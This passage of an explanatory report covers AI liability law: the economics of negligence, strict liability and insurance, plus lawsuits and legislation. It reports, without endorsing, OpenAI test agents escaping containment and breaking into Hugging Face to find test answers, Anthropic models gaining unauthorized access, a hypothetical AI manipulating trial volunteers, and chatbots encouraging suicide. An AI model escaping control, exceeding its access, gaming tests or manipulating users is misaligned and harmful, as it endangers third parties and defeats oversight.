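The rules also require different evidence. If victims can prove carelessness with probability *p* under a negligence rule, a careless company expects to pay $150*p* million, so the $40 million precaution is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 27 percent. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to show that the company's product hurt them. The company takes the precaution once it bears more than a third of the harm, because the precaution prevents $120 million of harm, and a third of that is $40 million. Liability can therefore change the decision even when the company doesn't pay for much of the harm it causes, though a company that pays for only a third will still sell too much of the product.

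Many scholars doubt that victims can prove negligence when nobody fully understands how a model works. Ramakrishnan thinks they exaggerate the problem. Courts judge human mistakes without knowing how a person's brain produced them, and they could judge a developer by its testing, its accident rates and its reasons for releasing the model. If a model does something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from that alone. In the most obvious cases, this would give victims much of what strict liability offers.

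Full strict liability would also counter the competitive pressure that made care unprofitable in the two-company example, because each company would do better by being careful whatever the other did. If its rival were careless, a company would lose $5 million a year by being careful and $50 million by being careless too. If its rival were careful, it would gain $30 million by being careful too and lose $75 million by undercutting the rival. A ban on the careless version would have the same result, but lawmakers would first have to work out how to define that version.

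### When the company cannot pay

This assumes that the company can pay the damages. A judgment-proof company can't, and damages beyond what it owns cannot deter it. Suppose that instead of a steady loss, the harm is a rare disaster costing $1.5 billion, with a 10 percent chance each year without the precaution and a 2 percent chance with it. Expected harm is the same as before, but the company has only $300 million to lose, including the value of the business.

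| $ millions a year | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 150 | 30 |
| Company's expected payment | 30 | 6 |
| Cost of the precaution | 0 | 40 |
| Company's net gain | 70 | 54 |

The precaution would cost the company $40 million and save it $24 million, so the company doesn't take it, even though the law makes it liable for all the harm. The precaution would be worth the cost to the company only if it had more than $500 million at stake.

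*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a small effect that economists have found in the other direction. Victims cannot later collect money that a company has already spent on care, so care costs a nearly bankrupt company slightly less than it seems to. In the example, the discount is 2 percent of $40 million, or $800,000. The discount is smallest for the unlikely disasters that matter most here.

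Negligence encourages precaution a little more than strict liability does when a company can't cover the damages. A careful company owes nothing under negligence, so the precaution saves the full $30 million and becomes worthwhile once the company has more than $400 million at stake. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main objections to strict liability for catastrophes. If a company will lose everything in a disaster regardless of how careful it was, it has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller, but it might have one under negligence, because a jury could find it not liable if it took care.

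Ramakrishnan's own figures also show that enterprise liability may achieve little. A developer worth $5 billion faces a possible disaster costing $200 billion and can choose among three safety programs.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected payment under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $75 million |
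| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic program. If courts treated the advanced program as reasonable care, a negligence rule would lead the developer to choose that program, because it would pay $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster. It would refuse the comprehensive program even if that program guaranteed that it won every lawsuit, because it would be spending $200 million to avoid a total cost of $60 million. This contradicts Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program. Moving from the advanced program to the comprehensive one would reduce society's expected harm by $800 million a year, for an extra $150 million.

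The problem affects some AI companies much more than others. Trout considered whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic's ability to pay depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Those finances are already out of date, but no company could pay for a disaster that kills a million people.

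### Insurance and minimum capital

Lawmakers could require the company to insure itself for the whole $1.5 billion. *Insuring emerging risks* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) compares this kind of requirement to mandatory car insurance. An insurer that could see whether the company had taken the precaution would charge about $30 million a year if it had and $150 million if it had not, plus expenses. The company would then save $120 million by spending $40 million on the precaution. But if the insurer could not tell, it would charge the same price either way. The company would then have none of its own money at stake and even less reason to be careful than when it was uninsured.

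The effect therefore depends on what the insurer can observe. Insurers can inspect a company, make it pay the first part of any loss, or refuse to cover it until it improves. Trout describes industries where insurers have done this well, and others where they underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. AI disasters are hard to price because there have been so few. Ordinary business policies almost certainly exclude the worst cases already, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

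Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes requiring the few leading developers to buy catastrophe insurance from a specialized insurer, ideally one that they own jointly. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others. An insurer owned by a single developer would not satisfy the requirement, since that developer would still bear its own risk.

Insurance premiums might also influence managers who have gradually come to assume that their product is safe. They can ignore a lawsuit they never expect to face, but they have to pay the premium this year. The insurer sets the premium with its own money at risk, and charges more if it thinks the product is less safe than the managers believe.

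A minimum capital rule is simpler than insurance. If the company had to keep more than $500 million at stake, it would take the precaution without an insurer having to check. According to Trout, some theory favors capital requirements when a company can affect how likely a disaster is, as in this example, and insurance when it can affect how large the disaster is. But capital requirements would shut out small companies, including careful ones.

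### Logue's case for physical harm

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues for making manufacturers and the businesses that deploy AI pay for all physical injuries arising from its use, such as those from self-driving cars and medical AI. Logue's case depends on three conditions:

- The AI business is the cheapest cost avoider among the parties that liability can influence.
- Consumers do not respond properly to the risk. They misjudge it, and their health insurers do not charge them more for using a dangerous AI product.
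- The risk that remains after reasonable precautions consists of separate accidents that insurers can cover, so the business can include the cost in its price.

Logue would replace lawsuits for these injuries with a federal program modeled on workers' compensation, which pays people hurt at work without requiring proof of fault. Officials would award fixed amounts for lost income, medical bills and suffering. If these amounts covered less than a third of the true harm, the hypothetical company would go back to skipping the precaution, and victims could no longer sue for the rest.

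Logue does not extend the plan to financial advice. If an AI adviser carelessly recommends the wrong investment or makes a mistake in carrying out a trade, the company should pay under existing principles. But even good advice loses money when the market falls, and it does so for all the clients at once. Enterprise liability would force the company to insure people against market crashes, which it can't prevent and couldn't afford to cover.

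The same reasoning is harder to apply to AI catastrophes. Car accidents mostly happen one at a time, but a single flaw in a model used by millions of people could hurt many of them on the same day. By Logue's third condition, such a disaster looks more like a market crash than a car accident. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a proposal for model legislation, nevertheless makes developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Logue's proposal is meant to deter ordinary injuries and compensate the people who suffer them, whereas a rule for catastrophes can hardly guarantee full compensation and has to be justified by deterrence.

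### Geistfeld's objection

Many victims already have their own insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that the usual case for enterprise liability leaves out how this affects costs. Someone whose health insurance already covers a broken leg would also pay, through higher prices, for the AI company's liability insurance for the same injury. Strict liability would greatly increase this double coverage. Even if it made products somewhat safer, the people it was meant to protect could end up worse off. Geistfeld is leading the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so the argument may influence judges.

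In the worked example, whether the objection holds depends on what a negligence rule would have achieved. If victims can never prove carelessness, only strict liability produces the precaution, and society gains $80 million a year net of the precaution's cost. Even if delivering compensation for the remaining $30 million of harm wasted another dollar for every dollar paid, strict liability would leave society $50 million better off. But if negligence would have produced the precaution anyway, strict liability adds $30 million of waste and no extra care. The case for strict liability then depends on its stopping products like the one that earned only $60 million.

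Logue argues that health insurance is a reason to make the AI company pay for injuries, because insured customers have too little reason to avoid dangerous products. Geistfeld argues instead that because customers already have health insurance, a second layer of insurance through liability is wasteful. Geistfeld's argument is weaker when the injured person is an outsider, because someone who never buys the product does not pay most of the price increase that liability causes.

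### Weil's damages for near misses

Some disasters would cause more harm than any company could pay for, so Weil proposes charging companies more for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer severe side effects. They could recover compensation for their injuries, and Weil would add punitive damages for the risk that the system's willingness to deceive people might have led to something much worse.

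If the company with $300 million causes a disaster, victims cannot collect $1.2 billion of their damages. Suppose there are five near misses for every disaster. A court could cover the missing amount by adding $240 million to the damages for each near miss. A careless company has a 10 percent chance of disaster each year, so it expects half a near miss and $120 million in added damages a year. If the precaution reduces near misses and disasters by the same proportion, a careful company expects to pay $24 million. Expected payments for the disaster itself bring the totals to $150 million and $30 million, the same as if the company could pay for a disaster in full. This calculation ignores that one award would use up most of the company's money before the next.

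The plan depends on having enough near misses. With only two for each disaster, each award would have to be $600 million, twice what the company has. Weil acknowledges this. If 1,000 near misses come before each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss. With Trout's limit of $20 billion, that is $20 trillion, but it falls to $200 billion if only ten near misses come first.

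A company could also prevent near misses without preventing disasters. For example, a $20 million filter might stop small, embarrassing failures but leave the 10 percent chance of disaster unchanged. The filter and the expected payment for a disaster would cost the company $50 million a year, compared with $70 million for the precaution and the payments that go with it. The company would buy the filter, and everyone else would lose the warning that small failures provide. To avoid this, courts would need to award the extra damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the large risk, which would be hard for a jury to determine.

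American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, so a company that had merely been unlucky would not owe them. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the victims' compensation. If a near miss did $2 million of damage, an extra $240 million would be 120 times as much. A legislature could relax the recklessness requirement but not the Court's limit, which is constitutional. Setting the damages would also require estimating the size of a disaster that did not happen, and Weil admits that researchers still need to develop methods for this.

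Ball's more basic objection is that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent extreme disasters, because managers avoid thinking about such risks. Weil's plan partly answers this by making companies face several smaller bills instead of one remote catastrophe, and at least one of those bills might arrive within the managers' lifetimes.

### Does liability reduce accidents?

Nobody has tested enterprise liability on AI, and studies of other accidents disagree.

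Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied traffic deaths in all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. During those years, some states adopted no-fault laws, which restrict an injured person's right to sue the driver responsible. Cohen and Dehejia estimated in 2004 that the laws increased traffic deaths by about 6 percent, which suggests that the prospect of a lawsuit had made people drive more carefully.

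Workers' compensation is a closer test, because American states adopted it in the early 20th century to replace negligence suits against employers. James Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell after the change, but Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose. Fishback attributed the rise to miners taking more risks when they could count on compensation, while mine owners could not easily supervise men scattered underground. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that without the modern system, workplace death rates would be as much as a third higher. They compared workers in states with different benefits and industries with different death rates, so other differences between those states and industries may explain part of the result.

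Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found an effect like the one in the mines among private pilots. A 1994 US law ended most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok compared planes before and after they reached that age and found that accidents became less likely once the manufacturer was no longer liable. Pilots and owners seem to have become more careful because they could no longer expect a payout. The study counts against Logue's second condition for any AI product whose user has real control over the risk, but it provides little evidence about bystanders.

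Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd reached the least favorable result for liability. They compared accidental deaths, excluding road deaths, in states that did and did not limit liability between 1981 and 2000. They estimated that the limits were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths overall. They suggested this was because lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of planes, because states choose when to change their laws and may do so for reasons that also affect accidents.

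One of two studies Trout cites on companies that cannot pay is a working paper by Judson Boomhower. It examines Texas oil and gas producers after the state required them to post a bond, a financial guarantee that they would meet their environmental obligations. Boomhower reported that about 6 percent of producers left the market immediately. They were mostly small and tended to have poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80 percent of those that stayed, oil production fell by about 4 percent, while the largest companies did not change. Environmental problems also declined sharply. The bond requirement changed both how carefully companies operated and how much they produced.

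A large company could escape liability by handing dangerous work to a small one with few assets to lose. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared American industries with more and less exposure to substances that cause disease years later. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. An AI developer could try to escape liability the same way by putting its riskiest product in a thinly funded subsidiary, unless insurance or capital rules applied to the subsidiary too.

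Liability seems to work best when the victims cannot protect themselves and the company can pay. Trout makes a similar argument from economic theory: liability adds less when the victims are customers, because they can punish the company for a dangerous product by leaving. Liability is therefore more useful for harm to outsiders than for harm to users, though several of the best-documented AI injuries so far involve users.

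### Harm that is hard to trace

Someone whose computer is attacked may not know which model the attacker used. Under negligence, the victim must also show that the developer tested too little and that more testing would have prevented the attack.

Courts have sometimes relaxed such requirements, as Calabresi himself did in a well-known 1998 case. A woman had developed a fatal lung disease after a government hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. It was hard to prove that the extra dose, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. Calabresi, by then a judge, ruled that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain harm, and that harm then occurs, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it.

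Lawmakers could go further and presume that the company caused the harm unless it proved otherwise. This would help most when the company has the records and the victim does not. But it would make companies pay for some harm they did not cause, for instance when a chatbot's user was already seriously ill. There would be fewer of these mistakes if the presumption applied only after victims had shown that the product behaved badly and that such behavior often leads to that kind of injury.

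Ramakrishnan points out that difficulties of proof can also influence how a company releases a model. A company that runs the model itself can keep logs that link the model to an attack. If it publishes the weights, the link may be impossible to prove, even though publication may be more dangerous. Strict liability does not offset this advantage of publishing, but a court could find a company negligent for choosing the riskier release without justification. Companies may also avoid testing for dangers if the results could become evidence against them. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or independent experts are needed alongside liability to make sure companies look for dangers.

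Some harms give nobody grounds to sue. Weil mentions misinformation, and a household whose electricity bill rises because of a data center would have similar trouble suing. A tax or a regulation is a better tool for these harms.

### Shared supply chains

Several companies may contribute to the same injury. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a local court can deal with the company that deployed it, but the foreign developer's responsibility is unclear. Making the developer pay for everything would be unwise. In Ramakrishnan's example, a university carelessly adapts a sound model to diagnose rare diseases. If the developer had to pay for the university's mistakes, it might stop supplying universities.

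Calabresi's approach would make the company that could most cheaply have prevented the harm pay for it. That might be the developer when the flaw was already in the model and the university when it added the flaw. Victims often cannot tell where the flaw came from, so lawmakers could let them recover from any company in the chain and leave the companies to divide the damages by contract or in court. A large developer would then have a reason to check that its business customers were careful and insured.

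Tran also considers a shared fund, like those for vaccine injuries, which could pay victims whose claims cross borders or who were harmed by a company that has since disappeared. But a company that pays the same contribution whatever it does gains nothing by being careful. Contributions would have to rise with the harm each company has caused, and someone would still need to find out which company caused which harm.

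### Late payments and lost benefits

Lawsuits are slow, and a company cares less about a payment that is years away. If the hypothetical company values each year's money at 10 percent less than the previous year's, a bill due in about ten and a half years counts for only a third of its size today. Any longer delay would make the company careless even under full liability. Courts can correct for this by adding interest from the date of the harm. Interest does not help with a manager who expects to leave before the bill is due, but insurance premiums do, because the company pays them while that manager is still making decisions.

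Heavy liability can also make companies too cautious, because they pay for all the harm but do not collect all the benefit. If the product that earned $60 million and closed under strict liability also gave $20 million a year of benefits to people who did not pay for them, society would gain $10 million from the careful version, and closing it would be a mistake. The company would have kept it going under negligence. Ramakrishnan thinks this is common with general-purpose AI, and worries less about whole products closing than about models refusing to help. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses might train its model to withhold that information from everyone, including the many people who need it.

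Weil and Shavell would deal with this by subsidizing the useful activity. In the example, a payment of $20 million would keep the careful product on the market. But Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not make the developer more willing to answer a question about doses, since it would receive the money whether or not its model answered. A subsidy for each useful kind of answer would be very difficult to run.

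Liability can encourage innovation. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that American manufacturers did more product research as their liability costs rose from low to moderate levels, and less when those costs were very high. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent, presumably because companies were looking for safer designs.

Ball suggests protecting companies from lawsuits if they meet agreed safety standards. This would give companies more certainty and preserve products that mostly benefit other people. It would also bring back the weakness of negligence, because a company that met the standard would have no financial reason to prevent the remaining harm or to tell anyone that the standard was too low.

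## Are courts and lawmakers making AI companies pay for harm?

Most attempts to make AI companies pay for harm rely on laws much older than the technology. State attorneys general and bereaved families have sued under consumer-protection, nuisance and product-liability law, mainly over what chatbots told their users. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, instead concerns how the company ran its research, and it comes closest to treating an organizational hazard as a legal wrong.

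### California's case

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when AI agents running on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test and had reached five customer datasets.

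The California Attorney General's Office, in *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments. A tester may need the safeguards off to find out what a model can do, but then only containment and monitoring remain to prevent harm, and California alleges that both were poor. It says the test environment had exploitable flaws and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

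California has accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public, and blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Attorney General Rob Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI accepts some of the facts and disputes what they mean.

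| California alleges that OpenAI | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| Let its agents attack Hugging Face | Acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed their isolation and compromised Hugging Face's systems |
| Lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but disclosed only 27 incidents publicly | Gave the state the larger figure itself, according to the complaint |
| Misled the public about its safety practices | Says its response since July has been extensive and transparent |
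| Obstructed the state's investigation | Says it has engaged constructively |
| Put growth ahead of safety | Says every major AI lab has identified the same challenge |

The claim about culture will probably be the hardest to prove. Eighty losses of control could be the result of recklessness, but also of running an enormous number of tests and recording failures carefully. To tell the difference, a court would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran, what warnings its managers received and what they did next. California says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. A judge can order the company to produce much more, which may be one of the most useful things about the suit.

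The state relies on two legal theories, unfair competition and public nuisance. Its Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Attorney General can enforce it without showing how much any particular person lost. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and a court can order whoever caused it to remove the danger.

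Nuisance law has a mixed record against large companies. Three former makers of lead paint agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment, holding that nuisance law did not extend to selling a lawful product. California's case against OpenAI resembles older nuisance cases, such as those against factories that polluted rivers, because the danger came from the company's own activity. OpenAI can still argue that it has fixed its test environment, so there is no nuisance left for the court to remove.

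### Remedies aimed at the company

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it oversees.

None of these remedies would delete or withdraw a particular model. An order about how OpenAI isolates and monitors its tests would apply to every model it tests afterward, while deleting the experimental models would not affect later ones. The suit also avoids a weakness of the AI Kill Switch Act, which leaves it unclear whether the government could act when a system escapes from a test.

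Any profits to be surrendered will be difficult to calculate, because an internal test brings in no revenue. A court might instead take back whatever OpenAI saved by testing carelessly. In the worked example, skipping the $40 million precaution leaves the company $28 million a year better off. If a court took back the $40 million each time it caught the company, the company would come out ahead by taking the precaution only if its yearly chance of being caught exceeded 70 percent. If the chance were lower, the penalties would have to make up the difference.

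OpenAI responded in statements to several news outlets, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) has the fullest version. OpenAI said that since the attack it had worked to understand and address "misaligned model activity", and it pointed to its own detailed technical report and an independent one it had commissioned, both public. It said it had also told the affected organizations, improved the safeguards on its research systems, and set up a framework for finding and disclosing more cases. It objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. It said it takes the problem seriously and will keep working with the Attorney General's Office to share information and advance practical safety standards for the whole industry.

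The objection about being singled out is partly fair, because Anthropic has also reported that its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. But it is a weak legal defense, since a court can find a whole industry careless. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although most of their competitors did the same. The objection is stronger as a point about policy. If the market rewards haste, an order that slows one developer's testing may help its rivals, unless the ruling prompts them to slow down too.

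### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on June 1, 2026. The state's complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), alleges that the company marketed the chatbot as safe and reliable while knowing that it could encourage suicide, help people plan violence and keep children hooked. It attributes these harms to a "quest to win the AI arms race". The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida wants damages, an injunction, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

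Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production. A manager who would barely notice a fine on the company might take more care if his own money were at stake. But companies often insure their executives or reimburse their legal costs, so personal liability may be less of a threat than it seems.

One lawsuit can supply evidence for another. The Florida complaint quotes diary entries that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read to a jury in May 2026, during Elon Musk's case against the company. "Making the money for us sounds great and all", he wrote about the idea of turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. An entry about corporate structure is far from proof that OpenAI neglected safety, but outsiders probably wouldn't have seen it without a trial.

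Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that these suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The states also say OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to keep people engaged, and Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted states to adopt policies covering the whole AI industry.

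Deception claims don't necessarily make products safer, because a company can comply with an order against misleading safety statements by making more modest ones and selling the same product. The counts about unfair design, negligence and nuisance could force the company to change the chatbot or how it is tested, but they are harder to prove.

### The chatbot death cases

Families began suing before the states did. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. She did not decide whether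 the app was defective or had caused the death.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and with families in three other states. They did not disclose the terms. The families avoided a long trial, but other chatbot companies still cannot tell whether a similar death would cost them $1 million or $100 million, and they may well assume the lower figure.

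The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

Many more suits have followed, and California's courts have grouped some of them in one coordinated proceeding, so an early ruling there on whether ChatGPT counts as a product would affect the whole group. The plaintiffs usually plead several legal theories. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for instance, combines strict product liability with negligence and unfair competition.

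Some private plaintiffs also want changes to the product. In a suit over a stalker whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly encouraged, the plaintiff wants a court to stop OpenAI from providing therapy through the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Such an order would apply to whichever model ChatGPT runs, so it would do more than retiring GPT-4o did.

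### Did the suits change the products?

Both companies changed their products after families or states sued.

| Suit | What the company did afterward |
|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI, October 2024 | Announced suicide-prevention messages the same day, and a separate model for teenagers in December; ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 |
| Raine against OpenAI, August 2025 | Introduced parental controls about a month later |
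| Florida against OpenAI, June 2026 | Launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 |

The order of events proves little by itself. Character.AI can't have designed its first changes in response to a complaint that arrived the same day, although it may have expected one. OpenAI had probably started some of its work on parental controls before the Raines sued.

The companies faced pressure besides the lawsuits. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and parents testified before the Senate. In October California passed a law on these chatbots, and Meta, which the Garcia and Raine families had not sued, announced parental controls for its AI characters. This suggests that companies would have acted even without being sued themselves.

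But the lawsuits were a large part of that pressure. Garcia and Raine's father were among the parents who testified, and Meta could see that it might be sued next. OpenAI announced its plans for parental controls on the day the Raines filed their complaint. A month later, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by what the company had done after the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The suits most likely brought the changes forward and influenced what they covered. ChatGPT for Teens is weaker evidence of this, because OpenAI had been adding protections for young users for almost a year before Florida sued.

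It is much less clear that the suits changed how OpenAI makes decisions. Bonta sued the company over its testing fourteen months after he was encouraged. If he proves his claims, OpenAI will have fixed the problem that grieving parents made public but taken similar risks where nobody outside the company was looking. That is what one would expect from a company that responds to each lawsuit separately. The two problems may also have little in common, since different teams presumably worked on them.

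### Will American courts impose strict liability?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Calo expects that plaintiffs will have to show that a company was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system. He still thinks negligence law can push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security.

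This can be reconciled with the Garcia ruling, which allowed product-liability claims to proceed, because "strict liability" covers two different rules. One makes people pay for any harm from abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Courts applying it traditionally consider how valuable the activity is to the community, and a judge who uses AI every day may hesitate to call it abnormally dangerous. Calo's condition about usefulness fits this rule well.

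The other rule covers defective products. When victims challenge a product's design, many courts compare its risks with its benefits and ask whether a safer design was practical. This is close to asking whether the company was careless, even though the liability is formally strict. California's rule favors victims more than most states' rules do. Since 1978, manufacturers there have had to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks once the victim shows that the design caused the injury.

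If Calo is right, lawsuits could still make the hypothetical company careful, but they would be less likely to stop it from selling a product that does more harm than good even with every reasonable precaution.

### Europe's new rules

The European Union has gone further by revising its Product Liability Directive to explicitly treat software, including AI, as a product. The revised directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the maker was careless.

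The directive makes these things easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to rebut it. Companies also remain responsible for defects they introduce through later updates, which suits AI products because developers change them often.

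Under the new directive, victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. The old directive let countries cap a company's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more, and the new one removes that option. A company can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has excluded this defense. AI developers will surely use it, since they often say nobody can fully predict what their models will do.

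The directive would not have covered the July break-in, because only individuals can claim under it and Hugging Face is a company, and because OpenAI had not put its experimental models on the market. The directive also excludes discrimination and purely financial losses, so a person rejected by a biased hiring tool must rely on other laws.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with some of those cases. It would have covered claims based on fault, allowing courts to order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, to presume that a company's carelessness had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of harms outside the product directive still depend on national laws, which vary by country.

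### Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. Axios describes the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, as the main federal law specifically about AI so far.

Members of Congress disagree about whether to expand or limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let victims and attorneys general bring product-liability claims against AI developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish information about how the models work and where they fail. Both bills will expire if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

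The same disagreement has held up child-safety legislation. According to Axios, a Senate bill would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing features that increase children's engagement, but the House passed a version without that duty. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, notes that a comprehensive AI bill is also still pending in Congress, despite support from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

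Preemption, where federal law overrides state law, may matter more to the lawsuits in this section than any new right to sue, because almost all of them rest on state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws.

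If a future preemption law overrode only AI-specific rules, California would lose laws like SB 53 but could still sue under its Unfair Competition Law, which applies to every business. If it also overrode general consumer and injury law as applied to AI, it could end most of the cases against OpenAI without putting anything in their place.

### Fines as a cost of doing business

If a court counted each of OpenAI's 80 losses of control as one violation, penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants would total $400,000. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, or about $400,000 every 16 minutes.

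But the total depends on how courts count violations, and California courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a court found that many violations by each of the two OpenAI defendants and imposed the full penalty, together they would owe $1.2 billion, or about a month of the company's 2025 revenue. California's claims about misleading the public could therefore cost OpenAI far more than its claims about the incidents themselves.

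Even a very large fine may not change a company that is rich enough. Rohit Chopra, the former FTC commissioner who wanted Facebook to lose its face-recognition technology, has argued for years that large companies treat penalties as a business cost, and he wrote in a 2018 memo that "FTC orders are not suggestions." He thinks regulators are much harsher with small offenders, often putting them out of business.

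Facebook is one of his main examples. In 2012 the FTC finalized an order against the company for deceiving users about how private their information was. The order imposed no fine, but required a privacy program and outside audits for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion. This was nearly 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty worldwide, but only 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Facebook's share price rose when the news leaked. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new order, which Meta denied.

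The pattern is weaker support for Chopra than it first appears. The 2012 order carried no fine, so Facebook's behavior over the next seven years cannot show that fines fail. The FTC's majority also argued that the agency would probably have won less money in court. Some of the conduct the agency complained about in 2023 began before Facebook had paid anything.

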